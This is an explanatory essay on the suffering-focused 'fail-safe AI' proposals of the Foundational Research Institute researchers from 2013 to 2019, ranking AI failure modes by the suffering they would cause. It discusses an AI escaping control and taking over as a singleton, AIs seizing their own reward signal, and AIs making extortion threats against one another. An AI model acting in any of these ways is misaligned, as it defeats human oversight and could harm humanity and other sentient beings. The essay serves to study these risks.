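# Early suffering-focused proposals for fail-safe AI and worst-case AI safety, 2013 to 2019

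## The researchers, their assumptions and their main writings

Suffering-focused fail-safe AI is a group of proposals for designing advanced artificial intelligence so that losing control of it would not lead to vast suffering. Most of the proposals come from a handful of researchers around the Foundational Research Institute, a small nonprofit founded in 2013 and renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. They started from a common worry in AI safety, that a machine far more capable than people might escape control and wipe out humanity. They then asked how much the possible versions of that catastrophe would differ.

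In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argued that the futures in which an uncontrolled AI destroys humanity may differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, so it is worth trying to influence which of them would come about. For example, two AIs that run factories might both escape control and end humanity. One then covers planets with machinery that cannot feel anything. The other does similar work with trillions of small worker programs that can feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to steer them. It also runs detailed simulations of evolving animal life to learn what it might meet elsewhere in space. Someone who cares about suffering has an overwhelming reason to prefer the first future, while someone who cares only whether humanity survives has no reason to prefer either.

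### Basic terms

The group most wanted to prevent what it called s-risks, short for suffering risks. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. To show how space settlement could make this scale possible, they cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around one such star were miserable, that would be 10^16 minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

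Suffering-focused ethics covers moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering, over creating good things. People hold these views for different reasons. Some think helping the worst off matters most. Others think that making existing people happy is more important than making new happy people, that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, or, like Epicurean and Buddhist thinkers, that happiness is simply the absence of suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe all of these positions but argue that nobody needs to accept any of them to want s-risks reduced, since nearly every moral view counts enormous suffering as bad.

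A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, may consider 10^20 happy lives as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad, and could therefore accept astronomical suffering for the sake of an even larger amount of happiness. People with suffering-focused views are much less willing to accept this.

Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what its designers, or humanity, want. In this group's writings the thing to align is usually a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. An agent with utility function U scores each action a by adding up, over all outcomes o, the probability of that outcome multiplied by its number:

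score(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. Whatever U leaves out has no influence on the choice. If U counts only factory output, and worker programs that suffer produce 0.001 per cent more than programs that do not, the agent builds the ones that suffer. Gloor argued more generally that an AI without an explicit preference against suffering would cause it for even the slightest benefit to its objective. He offered only a weak hint that suffering workers would be more efficient. Evolution has produced many sentient minds, so some of the easiest ways to build a mind may also produce the capacity for suffering.

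The term "fail-safe" comes from engineering. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off; if a hose bursts, the pressure drops and the brakes clamp on. The design doesn't stop hoses from bursting. Likewise, a fail-safe measure for AI, in the strict sense, makes the outcome less bad if control fails, without making failure less likely. The comparison makes the AI measure sound slightly better than it is, because a stopped train is safe, while a runaway AI with a fail-safe measure may still kill everyone. In a footnote on the word, Gloor requires only that the AI cause less suffering than it would have without the measure.

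### The institute and its members

On 11 July 2013 Brian Tomasik, then a software engineer on Microsoft's Bing search engine, opened a Facebook poll to name a new organisation that would study future suffering. *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, a chronology from Timelines that Issa Rice began, records the poll and Tomasik's departure from Microsoft that October to concentrate on research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page gives July 2013 as the founding date. It lists no expenses for that year, because volunteers did all the work, and 28,422 US dollars for 2014.

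Tomasik had been publishing essays about suffering and utilitarianism on his website since 2006. He writes on his personal page that he co-founded the institute, raised its entire budget for 2015 and hired its first full-time employee. An older staff page of the Center on Long-Term Risk also lists as co-founders Jonas Vollmer, who later became the organisation's co-executive director, and the moral psychologist Lucius Caviola.

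Caviola also co-founded the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The foundation and the institute had close legal and financial ties. The foundation's predecessors, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, ran the institute's activities in 2015. The institute was then a project of the foundation until the end of 2021, when its operations moved to an independent British charity.

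Six people wrote most of the relevant work. Tomasik wrote the early essays and was the institute's research lead in October 2016, when Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016) recorded his views on consciousness. Lukas Gloor wrote the 2016 report that set out fail-safe measures as a programme, and that September he and David Althaus published a broader case for reducing s-risks. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at the institute from 2016 to 2018 and then a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, developed one of Gloor's suggestions in a note on backup utility functions. Max Daniel, the institute's executive director, brought s-risks to a wider audience with a talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference in Boston in June 2017. Kaj Sotala, who had received one of the Future of Life Institute's first AI safety grants in 2015,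 wrote the 2017 journal article with Gloor. Tobias Baumann wrote a series of posts on the technical side, including *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*.

These researchers influenced one another's work. Gloor credited Tomasik with the central idea of the 2016 report, thanked Oesterheld and Daniel for contributing ideas and scenarios, and received comments on the text from Sotala and Althaus. Sotala and Gloor then reprinted material from that report in their article. Agreement among these writings is therefore weaker support than agreement among separate groups would be. The acknowledgements do include some readers from the wider AI safety field, such as Jan Leike.

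The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced its new name on 6 March 2020. It explained that the old name had come across as confusing and grandiose for such a small research group, and that British law protects the word "institute". The staff put "suffering" in the tagline rather than the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity and near-term activism. The announcement also covered a change of strategy over the previous year: a move to London, a new research director, Jesse Clifton, and Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict. The Center wrote in the forum thread *Does the Center on Long-Term Risk get funding from the Long-Term Future Fund?* that the agenda came out at the end of 2019. The agenda marks the end of the period in which fail-safe design was a main theme. Some of those involved stayed on in other roles, and Daniel, Baumann and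 Clifton were all trustees of the Center in 2026.

| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tomasik, *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* | Which kinds of research to advance ahead of others |
| 2014 | Tomasik, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* | How different kinds of AI might cause or prevent suffering |
| June 2016 | Gloor, *Suffering-focused AI safety* (report FRI-16-1) | Types of bad AI outcome and a first list of measures against them |
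| September 2016 | Althaus and Gloor, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* | The general case for working on s-risks |
| 2016 | Oesterheld, note on backup utility functions | A second goal that takes over if the main one fails a test |
| June 2017 | Daniel, talk in Boston on s-risks | S-risks as the worst kind of existential risk |
| 2017 | Sotala and Gloor, article in the journal *Informatica* | Superintelligence as a cause of s-risks and as protection from them |
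| February 2018 | Baumann, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* | A harmless target for other agents' threats |
| About 2018 | Baumann, *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* and a companion post on focus areas | A name and a work plan for the technical field |
| By 2019 | Tomasik, *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* | Why an almost correct goal might be worse than a wholly wrong one |
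| End of 2019 | Clifton, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* | A research agenda on how conflicts among powerful AIs arise |

### The kind of AI they had in mind

Gloor's report opens with a list of what has to go right for a good future. The right group must build the AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival can stop it. That group must know how to put values into a machine and have an adequate description of those values. It may also need the correct decision theory, the rules by which the machine turns beliefs and values into choices.

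The list assumes that a single superintelligent agent, with a goal that somebody specified or failed to specify, ends up in charge. Both Gloor's report and the 2017 article rely on the term "singleton", which Nick Bostrom had coined for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom is the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this discussion. Some of Gloor's suggestions also make sense only if an ordinary research system could improve itself to superintelligence before its makers noticed, an event known as a hard takeoff.

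Once in charge, the agent would expand. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, wrote about the drives common to most goal-seeking systems, and Gloor took from him the argument that colonising space serves almost any goal because it brings control over the most resources. Expansion turns a disaster on one planet into a possible s-risk, because an AI whose resources spanned galaxies would cause an astronomical amount of suffering even if it used only a small part of them in ways that involve suffering.

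The group was less sure of some parts of this picture than others. Gloor allowed for wars between several expanding AIs. He also distinguished the main ways of building AI discussed in 2016, and after DeepMind's recent successes he thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would run on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Baumann doubted that superintelligence would arrive suddenly and expected a gradual transition spread over many systems. He conceded that this might be a reason for pessimism about anyone's influence on the long-run future.

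Drexler (2019), writing from outside the suffering-focused community, questioned the use of a rational agent with a utility function as the starting point. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he pointed out that this began as an idealised model of human decision makers, while the AI systems people were actually developing were quite unlike minds. Today's language-model agents acquire their behaviour through training on text and feedback, so they contain no separate utility function that a designer could edit. Newer work in the same spirit therefore acts on the training. Stastny (2025), in *Plan B*, presented early results on training language models to fail less severely, and in 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page lists harmful propensities in AI systems as a current focus.

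That difference matters more for some proposals than for others. A backup goal requires a machine that stores its goal in a particular place and has a mechanism for switching it, but the underlying observation that failures differ in how much suffering they cause does not depend on utility functions.

### Two meanings of "worst case"

Baumann's name for the field, worst-case AI safety, is easily confused with the older machine learning term "worst-case performance", which means how well a system does on the input it handles worst. Average-case performance is how well it does over the inputs it usually meets. Ordinary training reduces the average error, while a worst-case guarantee limits the maximum error over every input. A vision system that reads 9,999 road signs in 10,000 correctly has excellent average performance, but no guarantee that it will correctly read a sign with a sticker on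 it.

Baumann used "worst-case AI safety" to mean technical work on designing powerful AI so that it reliably avoids s-risks. The AI must not create large amounts of suffering as a means to its ends, and conflicts between AIs, or between AIs and humans, must not escalate into disaster. In such conflicts, other agents might create suffering to extort the AI, or the AI might make such threats itself and carry them out. Baumann thus ranks outcomes by how much suffering they contain, whereas the engineer ranks inputs by how large an error they provoke. An AI could misread thousands of inputs without anyone suffering much, or obey its owner on every input and still produce an s-risk because the owner was cruel or indifferent to some kinds of minds.

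The name "worst-case AI safety" does not imply a forecast. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on people's reasons for assuming the worst, Mary Phuong suggests separating two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to concentrate effort on the cases where they do. Baumann's programme concerns the second question. One can think s-risks improbable and still work on them because they would be so bad.

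Fail-safe measures and worst-case AI safety overlap only partly. Baumann's example is the surrogate goal, an otherwise unimportant goal that a designer adds to an AI so that threats target it instead of what the AI really values. Adding one to a fully aligned AI may prevent an s-risk, which makes it worst-case safety work, but it is not a fail-safe measure because control has not failed. Conversely, people with no special concern for suffering might want fail-safe measures as a second line of defence behind alignment.

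### From the whole field to its parts

Before the institute turned to fail-safe design, Gloor wrote, its staff concentrated on whether AI safety as a whole is good or bad for people whose priority is to reduce suffering. Successful safety work leads to a controlled AI, one with the goals its builders intended, but the builders might be vengeful or might care nothing for animals and digital minds. No safety work at all probably leads to an uncontrolled AI, with goals nobody intended, which might create suffering as a by-product of its projects. Partly successful work might produce a near miss, an AI whose goals are close to the intended ones but contain an error that makes the outcome very bad. More safety research changes the probabilities of all these outcomes at once, and nobody had trustworthy figures for any of them.

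Gloor came to think that whether AI safety work as a whole reduces suffering mattered less than it had seemed, because AI safety is a broad category and people can choose which parts of it to work on. Suppose that half the work in the field lowers expected suffering by five units and the other half raises it by four. The field as a whole then lowers expected suffering by one unit. Establishing this would take enormous labour, and the result would be nearly useless to a researcher who could simply join the better half. He concluded more generally that dividing up broad categories can itself be a step towards progress.

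Gloor's own division had three parts: influencing the values that people would put into a controlled AI, safety work aimed at the most dangerous kinds of failure, and "graceful fails", which are safety nets for when control is already lost. He called the last two "fail-safe", but only graceful fails meet the strict definition, since work on the most dangerous failures tries to make them rarer. An early edition of the report, published under the institute's old name, had the subtitle *Why "fail-safe" measures might be our top intervention*. The edition that bears the Center's name has a more modest subtitle, *In favor of "fail-safe" measures*.

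The new question was easier to act on, but the institute still faced some of the old uncertainties. Gloor recommended solving the problems behind the worst near misses first, because a near miss may contain more suffering than an uncontrolled AI would. A few paragraphs later, he argued for safety work on the most likely route to superintelligence, but part of that argument holds only if uncontrolled AI is worse, in expectation, than controlled or nearly controlled AI. These positions are compatible, since the worst near misses might be terrible even if the average one is not. But choosing which parts of AI safety to work on still requires a view on which failures cause the most suffering.

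## Ranking AI failures by the suffering they would cause

Gloor sorted bad outcomes by how closely they matched what the builders of the first superintelligence intended. In his report, a controlled AI with bad goals is Type I, a near miss is Type II and an uncontrolled AI is Type III. He left open which type would contain the most suffering, so the numbers are not a ranking.

Many of his examples have counterparts in Tomasik's 2014 essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, which discusses worker programs that suffer, painful scientific simulations, sadists with access to enormous computing power, and simulated people who come out slightly wrong. Tomasik also explained that he preferred the terms "controlled" and "uncontrolled" to the more common "friendly AI" because a machine under the firm control of cruel people would hardly be friendly. He kept revising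 the essay, which now cites work from 2016, so it is unclear from the two texts alone who thought of each example first.

### Controlled AI with bad goals

In a Type I outcome, the engineering succeeds, and the suffering comes from the builders' goals. Builders who care only about humans might produce an AI that ignores the pain of its worker programs and of animals in a simulation of Earth's past. Vengeful builders, such as the religious fundamentalists in Gloor's example, could use the AI to punish sinners.

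An AI that maximises happiness could also cause suffering. Gloor considered one that makes no concessions to people with other values. Other things being equal, it would prefer to avoid suffering, but avoiding it takes time. Bostrom had estimated that every second of delay in settling space forfeits 10^14 potential lives, and Sotala and Gloor imagined an AI that takes this estimate literally. If designing painless colonisation robots took one extra day, the delay would forfeit about 8.6 × 10^18 potential lives by that estimate, so the AI might well send robots that suffer. In a footnote, Gloor suggested that a happiness maximiser willing to cooperate with suffering reducers could prevent most of this by-product suffering if it gave up a modest share of its happy simulations, perhaps no more than 15 per cent. He gave no calculation for this figure.

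His last Type I case is an AI that gives every living person a planet or a galaxy and sets no rules for what happens there. Some owners would enjoy hurting others. Even if only one in a million did, that would be 8,000 people out of eight billion, each with the resources of at least a planet.

### Uncontrolled AI and suffering as a by-product

A Type III AI will probably have goals that have nothing to do with sentient beings, unless its design imitates the human brain. The standard example is the "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips feel nothing, so any suffering has to come from what the AI builds and runs to make them.

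Even a simple goal requires a lot of such work. The AI has to invent technologies, gather materials, coordinate an expansion across space and prepare for rivals. Tomasik used the term "suffering subroutines" for the parts of this machinery that might feel pain. He thought robots that navigate and avoid danger using roughly the same algorithms as animals might feel something like stress or fear. An AI could switch off physical pain in a robot it sends into battle, but a sufficiently intelligent robot might still be distressed by failing at its task. Gloor was more guarded and said it was unclear whether workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered.

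Sotala and Gloor also drew on psychology to argue that such workers might have bad feelings without good ones to balance them. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson hypothesized that negative emotions trigger specific responses, as fear triggers flight, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, through which an individual builds skills and friendships. A central AI that supplies everything its workers need has a use for the specific responses, but much less use for workers who build up their own resources. The argument requires that Fredrickson is right and that the AI steers its workers with something like emotions.

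Simulations are the other large source of suffering. Gloor had in mind simulations of evolution run many times over on planet-sized computers. Bostrom had described an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, studies their psychology and then deletes them. He called such mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". Tomasik gave a reason to expect detailed simulations. Some systems may have no mathematical shortcut, so the only way to learn what they do is to run them step by step.

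Gloor's remaining Type III case is war between AIs. If intelligent life is common enough, expanding AIs will eventually meet, and some may be building civilisations of happy beings. They might compromise, or they might fight wherever their territories touch.

Tomasik tried to estimate how much suffering some of these possibilities would cause or prevent, comparing a typical uncontrolled AI with a "human-inspired" one. He called the numbers made up. They use arbitrary units, counting suffering as negative and prevented suffering as positive.

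| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Behaviour that humans would call crazy or extreme | −10 (with a question mark) | none given |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none given | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | none given | −15 |
| Wild animals, preserved or simulated | none given | −3.2 |
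| Ways of making the universe larger or longer-lived | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways of reducing suffering | none given | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

The −100 for valued simulations covers things like violent games with conscious monsters, or a simulated party where spiders on the ceiling eat insects that can feel being eaten. Tomasik did not think most such simulations would contain intense suffering, but he thought people might run a very large number of them. The two sums are so close that a small change to any big entry would reverse the order. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that a first guess might favour the human-inspired AI, but the table does not support this. Perhaps he changed some numbers without updating the sentence. The table is useful mainly as a list of what an estimate would have to include.

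### Maximizers and protectors

In Gloor's Type III scenarios, the AI's goal itself involves little or no suffering. The suffering comes from the supporting work, so it matters how much of its resources the AI can spare for that work. Gloor credited the researcher Carl Shulman with pointing out to him that an AI with a modest goal could therefore be worse than one with an insatiable goal.

Every computation a paperclip maximizer runs uses matter that it could have turned into paperclips. Gloor contrasted it with a "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe. Once the paperclip is in a vault, the protector has no better use for the rest of the galaxy than making the vault slightly safer. It could simulate a million alien civilisations in case one of them someday comes for the paperclip. Gloor put AIs that seize control of their own reward signal in the same class,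 because sending themselves the maximum reward takes very little matter. Tomasik wrote that a clever AI of this kind might still use a galaxy to defend itself against aliens, check its basic beliefs about reality, and look for ways to change physics so that the reward lasts longer.

A simple formula shows how large the difference could be:

suffering = R × i × s

Here R is the amount of resources the AI controls, i is the share it uses for instrumental computation, and s is the share of that computation that suffers. In an invented example, both AIs control the same amount of territory, so R is 1 for each. The maximizer uses 1 per cent of its resources for instrumental computation and the protector uses 99 per cent. In both, 0.1 per cent of that computation suffers.

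- Maximizer: 1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001
- Protector: 1 × 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099

The protector causes 99 times as much suffering. The value of s doesn't affect the ratio as long as it is the same for both.

But an AI with a modest goal might control less territory. Tomasik's example is an AI told to become 70 per cent sure that it has made one paperclip and then shut down its plans for space. A protector that controlled less than a ninety-ninth of the maximizer's territory would cause less suffering than the maximizer. Bostrom doubted that modest goals lead to modest behaviour, because an AI that accepts the first plan with a 95 per cent chance of success might choose one that needs cosmic resources. Tomasik replied that designers could make the AI consider simple plans first.

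The calculation also treats paperclip production as painless. If a thousandth of the production machinery suffered too, the maximizer's total would rise to 0.001 and its advantage over the protector would disappear. Tomasik answered that he expected mature factories to consist mostly of simple machines repeating fixed steps, with only a few intelligent supervisors, so most of a maximizer's activity might involve no minds that warrant concern. This is plausible for paperclips, but less so for a goal that itself requires complicated computation.

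Gloor raised a further difficulty in a footnote. A protector wants so little that other AIs could easily bargain with it, and it might help maximizers with their projects in return for some benefit. Suppose it hands over 90 per cent of its resources to making paperclips, on the maximizer's terms. Its share of instrumental computation falls to 10.8 per cent (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01), making it about 11 times as bad as the maximizer instead of 99 times. But an AI that has already defeated every rival on Earth may have no one within reach to bargain with.

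Tomasik presented the same contrast, thanking an unnamed friend for it, and noted that a maximizer might want to create new universes to hold more paperclips. An AI that wants at least one paperclip on every planet might prefer fewer planets. If creating universes is possible, this difference could easily outweigh a factor of 99. The argument therefore works for two AIs that have equal territory, run factories that cause no suffering, have nobody to trade with and cannot create universes. It gives good reason to doubt that an easily satisfied AI must be safe, but it is not enough to rank real designs.

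### Near misses

In ordinary safety work, a near miss is an accident that almost happened and hurt nobody. Tomasik noted on his website Reducing Suffering that the term means almost the opposite in AI alignment, and he referred readers to Althaus's 2014 explanation of the idea.

Gloor's main Type II example is an AI whose goal describes sentient or human-like beings and the conditions that are supposed to be good for them. Because of a programming mistake or an unforeseen loophole, the conditions are bad for these beings, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with such beings. Tomasik imagined people asking an AI for as many happy creatures as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates brains with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In the 2014 essay he had suggested that this might happen, for example, if the AI simplified human brains to save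 computing power and the resulting people went mad.

An AI can also have the right goal but be flawed in other ways. Gloor mentioned bad priors (the probabilities an AI starts from before it sees evidence), a bad ontology (its inventory of what exists) and a bad decision theory. He didn't develop an example, but one might be an AI that protects everyone it recognises as a person, with an ontology that doesn't include people who run on computers.

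Sotala and Gloor worried about AIs that learn values from human behaviour and history, because people have sometimes valued other things above the relief of pain. In Victorian London, some opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper sexual dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to values like that could preserve suffering by following human wishes.

The case for ranking near misses below total failure rests on how each AI uses its resources. A paperclip maximizer makes minds only when they are useful, whereas an AI whose goal is to create happy minds devotes nearly everything to making them. Using the invented numbers above, suppose a near-miss AI spends 99 per cent of its resources on minds, and one in a hundred of those minds is miserable. Its total suffering is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which is 990 times the maximizer's and 10 times the protector's.

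This can happen only if the AI's goal calls for creating sentient beings, not just looking after existing ones. The error must also spoil the new beings' lives without stopping the AI from creating them, and people must be unable to correct it. Tomasik thought a successfully controlled AI was less dangerous in this respect because its owners would notice the misery and stop it.

Concern for animals could make such an error worse. If animal advocates persuade humanity to want happy animals everywhere, a near miss might produce a universe of disturbed cows. Tomasik estimated very roughly that an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person, since a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion. Someone who gives a cow more than a twenty-eighth of a human's moral weight should therefore expect more suffering from a universe of disturbed cows than from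 one of disturbed people.

Tomasik also found near misses in ordinary life. Some Buddhist organisations buy captive birds to set them free as an act of mercy. Hunters respond by trapping birds to sell, keeping them in appalling conditions and recapturing them after their release. Hunters would not have trapped these birds if the buyers had cared nothing for them. The example shows that a partly successful transfer of values can do more harm than none, but not how often this would happen with AI. Tomasik presumed that concern for animals currently prevents more suffering than it causes.

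He was also unsure that near misses are worse overall. An AI with slightly wrong human values might still avoid the most extreme agony, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximizer's goal would not stop it from causing such agony in its simulations. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience and create far less of it than an aligned AI would. He worried most about a small group of near misses that almost completely reverse the goal, so that the AI would seek out what people consider worst.

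Such a group could dominate the average even if it is tiny. Let an uncontrolled AI cause 1 unit of suffering, an ordinary near miss 0.5 units and a reversed one 10,000 units, all invented figures, and let q be the share of near misses that are reversed. Near misses are worse on average when

10,000q + 0.5(1 − q) > 1

This is true once q exceeds about 1 in 20,000. People can thus agree that most near misses are milder than total failure and still disagree about the average, because they guess differently about a very rare error. Tomasik said he knew too little to have a firm opinion. Whether alignment research makes near misses more likely is a separate question that affects where effort should go.

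### Suffering that a superintelligence could prevent

Gloor's typology concerns suffering that an AI causes. In their 2017 article, Gloor and Sotala also considered s-risks that could arise without a superintelligence and that a well-designed one might stop.

Competition is one possible source of suffering. Bostrom had described a future economy of brain uploads, digital copies of human minds that work nearly all the time. If anxious or unhappy minds turned out to be more productive, firms that used them would drive out the others, even if every owner would have preferred happy workers. The economist Robin Hanson expected uploads to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor objected that this relied on a fortunate match between well-being and economic pressure. A superintelligence with no rivals could forbid the use of unhappy minds, while a single firm that gave them up would lose to its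 competitors.

Technology might also increase the scale of cruelty. Players of today's computer games routinely kill thousands of simulated opponents. If the opponents were sentient, a billion players killing 10,000 each would cause 10^13 violent deaths, even if none of the players were sadistic in other parts of their lives.

Sotala and Gloor reported two more optimistic arguments. Ben West, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2017, argued that people are "not evil, just lazy": they tolerate factory farming because it is the cheapest way to get meat, and would drop it if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Shulman had argued in 2012 that if pleasure and pain take equal amounts of energy to produce, even a weak preference for pleasure among future civilisations could make happiness outweigh suffering. Sotala and Gloor accepted that this makes a net surplus of suffering less likely.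 But future civilisations might also create intense suffering deliberately, as a threat, and the total suffering could be astronomical even if there were more happiness.

If these other s-risks are substantial, they change how one should rank AI failures. An AI that causes some suffering but ends an economy that would have caused more would reduce total suffering, so comparing it with an empty universe makes it look worse than it is.

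A ranking also depends on moral views, and Sotala and Gloor distinguished three outcomes to show how. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", the suffering of only a fraction of a huge population reaches the scale of an s-risk. In a "net suffering outcome", miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", they do so among everyone who will ever live. A population of 10^20 in which one person in a million is miserable contains 10^14 miserable people, an astronomical number, but happy lives outnumber miserable ones by almost a million to one.

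A classical utilitarian might accept an astronomical or net suffering outcome in exchange for greater happiness, but never a pan-generational one. For a strong prioritarian, who gives the greatest weight to helping the worst off, the 10^14 miserable people come first, however many others are happy. A believer in rights might object that a mind in unbearable pain with no way out has lost its autonomy. Two people could therefore agree on the facts about two AI failures and still rank them in opposite orders. A classical utilitarian would probably choose that population of 10^20 over an AI that leaves the galaxy empty of minds, while someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would choose the empty galaxy if the misery was severe enough.

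### Doubts about sentience and simulation

These rankings rest entirely on reasoning about scenarios. Nobody has measured any of the quantities involved, and there is no past case of a runaway superintelligence. The closest thing to data in Sotala and Gloor is a survey in which most hospital patients with severe illnesses rated conditions such as incontinence or dependence on a feeding tube as worse than death. This supports the idea that individuals can suffer fates worse than death, but it doesn't show how likely a whole civilisation is to suffer one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, written several years later, still describes the most likely causes of s-risks as hypothesised.

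The largest doubt is whether an AI's internal programs would feel anything. Sotala and Gloor called this a central and unresolved problem. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI would create huge numbers of sufferers by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, the AI might create few. Later work has not settled the question. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) said only that some digital minds might be sentient, and the Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) lists criteria for consciousness as a research topic.

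The philosopher Susan Schneider argued that even an AI capable of sentience might have little of it. In humans, she argued, consciousness goes with unfamiliar tasks that require attention, while an experienced driver on a familiar road relies on unconscious processing. A superintelligence might be an expert at everything, and so might rely on unconscious processing too. Tomasik agreed with her about routine production but not about research, because he thought searching through large stores of knowledge could resemble what a conscious brain does.

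This doubt weakens the case for worrying about uncontrolled AI more than the case for worrying about near misses. A paperclip maximizer would create suffering only if its tools happened to be sentient, whereas the near-miss AI in Tomasik's example tries to create sentient minds. Its universe would contain no suffering only if it also failed at that.

It's also uncertain whether a superintelligence would run the painful simulations. Tomasik thought that an exact simulation of a planet would probably need a computer larger than the planet, so an AI with billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds in full detail. He thought the AI would more likely model most of a planet coarsely and save the detail for important parts, such as the cells of any organisms that evolved. It might also learn about the origins of life from laboratory experiments. If climate and geography largely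 determine how a civilisation ends up, coarse models might be enough, and the coarser the model, the weaker the reason to think that anything in it feels pain. In Tomasik's table of made-up figures, removing the line for experiments and simulations would change the totals from −210 and −228.2 to −130 and −168.2.

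## Deciding where effort should go

Researchers who want to reduce suffering have to choose what to work on, even though nobody can rank the possible failures of AI with much confidence. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann argued for his field using three criteria that effective altruists often use to compare causes: importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra work is likely to get), and neglectedness (how little attention others give the problem). Gloor had made much the same case in 2016, and added that people with very different moral views could support the work.

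### The case for working on the worst failures

Baumann assumed that advanced AI will probably transform the long-term future. Given that, he thought the choice between focusing on alignment and focusing on avoiding the worst outcomes was mainly a moral question. Gloor illustrated one answer in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, a 2018 essay last updated in July 2021. He calls views "downside-focused" if in practice they recommend making bad things less likely rather than making very good things more likely.

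He imagined a 10 per cent chance that life on Earth continues for ever as it is today, and a 10 per cent chance that space settlement creates suffering on a cosmic scale. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise. Another would cut the chance of the cosmic disaster from 10 to 9 per cent. If the disaster contains a million times as much suffering as business as usual (an invented figure), the first project removes 0.1 Earths' worth of expected suffering and the second removes 10,000.

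This comparison counts only suffering. Gloor set a rough threshold for calling a view downside-focused: under it, preventing extreme suffering must be at least 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating the best possible happiness. Classical utilitarians who are optimistic about the future fall well below that threshold, and he agreed that they should prioritize bringing about a very good future.

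The argument for tractability starts from the premise that many things must go right for such a future. If each of the four requirements in Gloor's 2016 report had an independent 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be 24 per cent. Someone who wants only to avoid the worst outcomes can accept a much wider range of results, including many in which humanity loses control.

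But the four requirements are probably not independent, since a team good enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Avoiding s-risks also means blocking many different routes to astronomical suffering, and Gloor argued in the 2018 essay that several unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6 per cent, and blocking one lowers this only to about 8.6 per cent. The modest aim is therefore much easier only if a few routes account for most of the expected suffering.

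Baumann himself raised a more serious difficulty. He thought worst-case safety was plausibly "somewhat more tractable" than alignment, but conceded that the main challenge might be to get any reliable guarantee about how an advanced AI will behave. If engineers can't tell whether a trained system will keep to any rule once it is far more capable than the version they tested, they can't rely on it to promote human values or to avoid creating miserable minds, even though the second rule is shorter.

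Baumann replied that the usual doubts about tractability, such as the chance that new kinds of AI will make early work useless, apply equally to alignment, so worst-case safety is at least as tractable. This doesn't quite follow, because worst-case safety might be harder to test. Developers can check every day whether a system does what its users ask, but they may find out whether a safeguard against s-risks works only in an unprecedented disaster.

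The claim that the work is neglected was easier to defend. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor observed that discussions of humanity's future often consider only extinction and utopia. Baumann added that estimates of neglect should also count the effort a problem will attract later. He expected alignment to attract a great deal, because a powerful AI that doesn't reliably do what its owner wants has little economic value. He saw no similar commercial reason to guard against s-risks and doubted that such work would ever become mainstream.

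That makes each extra researcher more valuable but success less likely. A safeguard reduces suffering only if the people who build the AI install it, and Baumann himself expected them to have little reason to. He called this bad news but didn't consider whether it cancels the advantage of working in a neglected field.

Gloor described fail-safe measures as positive, or at worst "unobjectionable", for virtually all value systems, but whether this is true depends on the measure. In his later essay, he imagined a nearly perfect future in which some people suffer because of a particular problem. Almost everyone would want to solve the problem, but very few would want to prevent the suffering by preventing the whole future, including its happiness. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that sometimes disabled a well-aligned AI would have far fewer supporters than one that acted only after a failure.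 Baumann expected few serious conflicts of this sort, because people will design artificial agents from scratch and can include both alignment and precautions against suffering.

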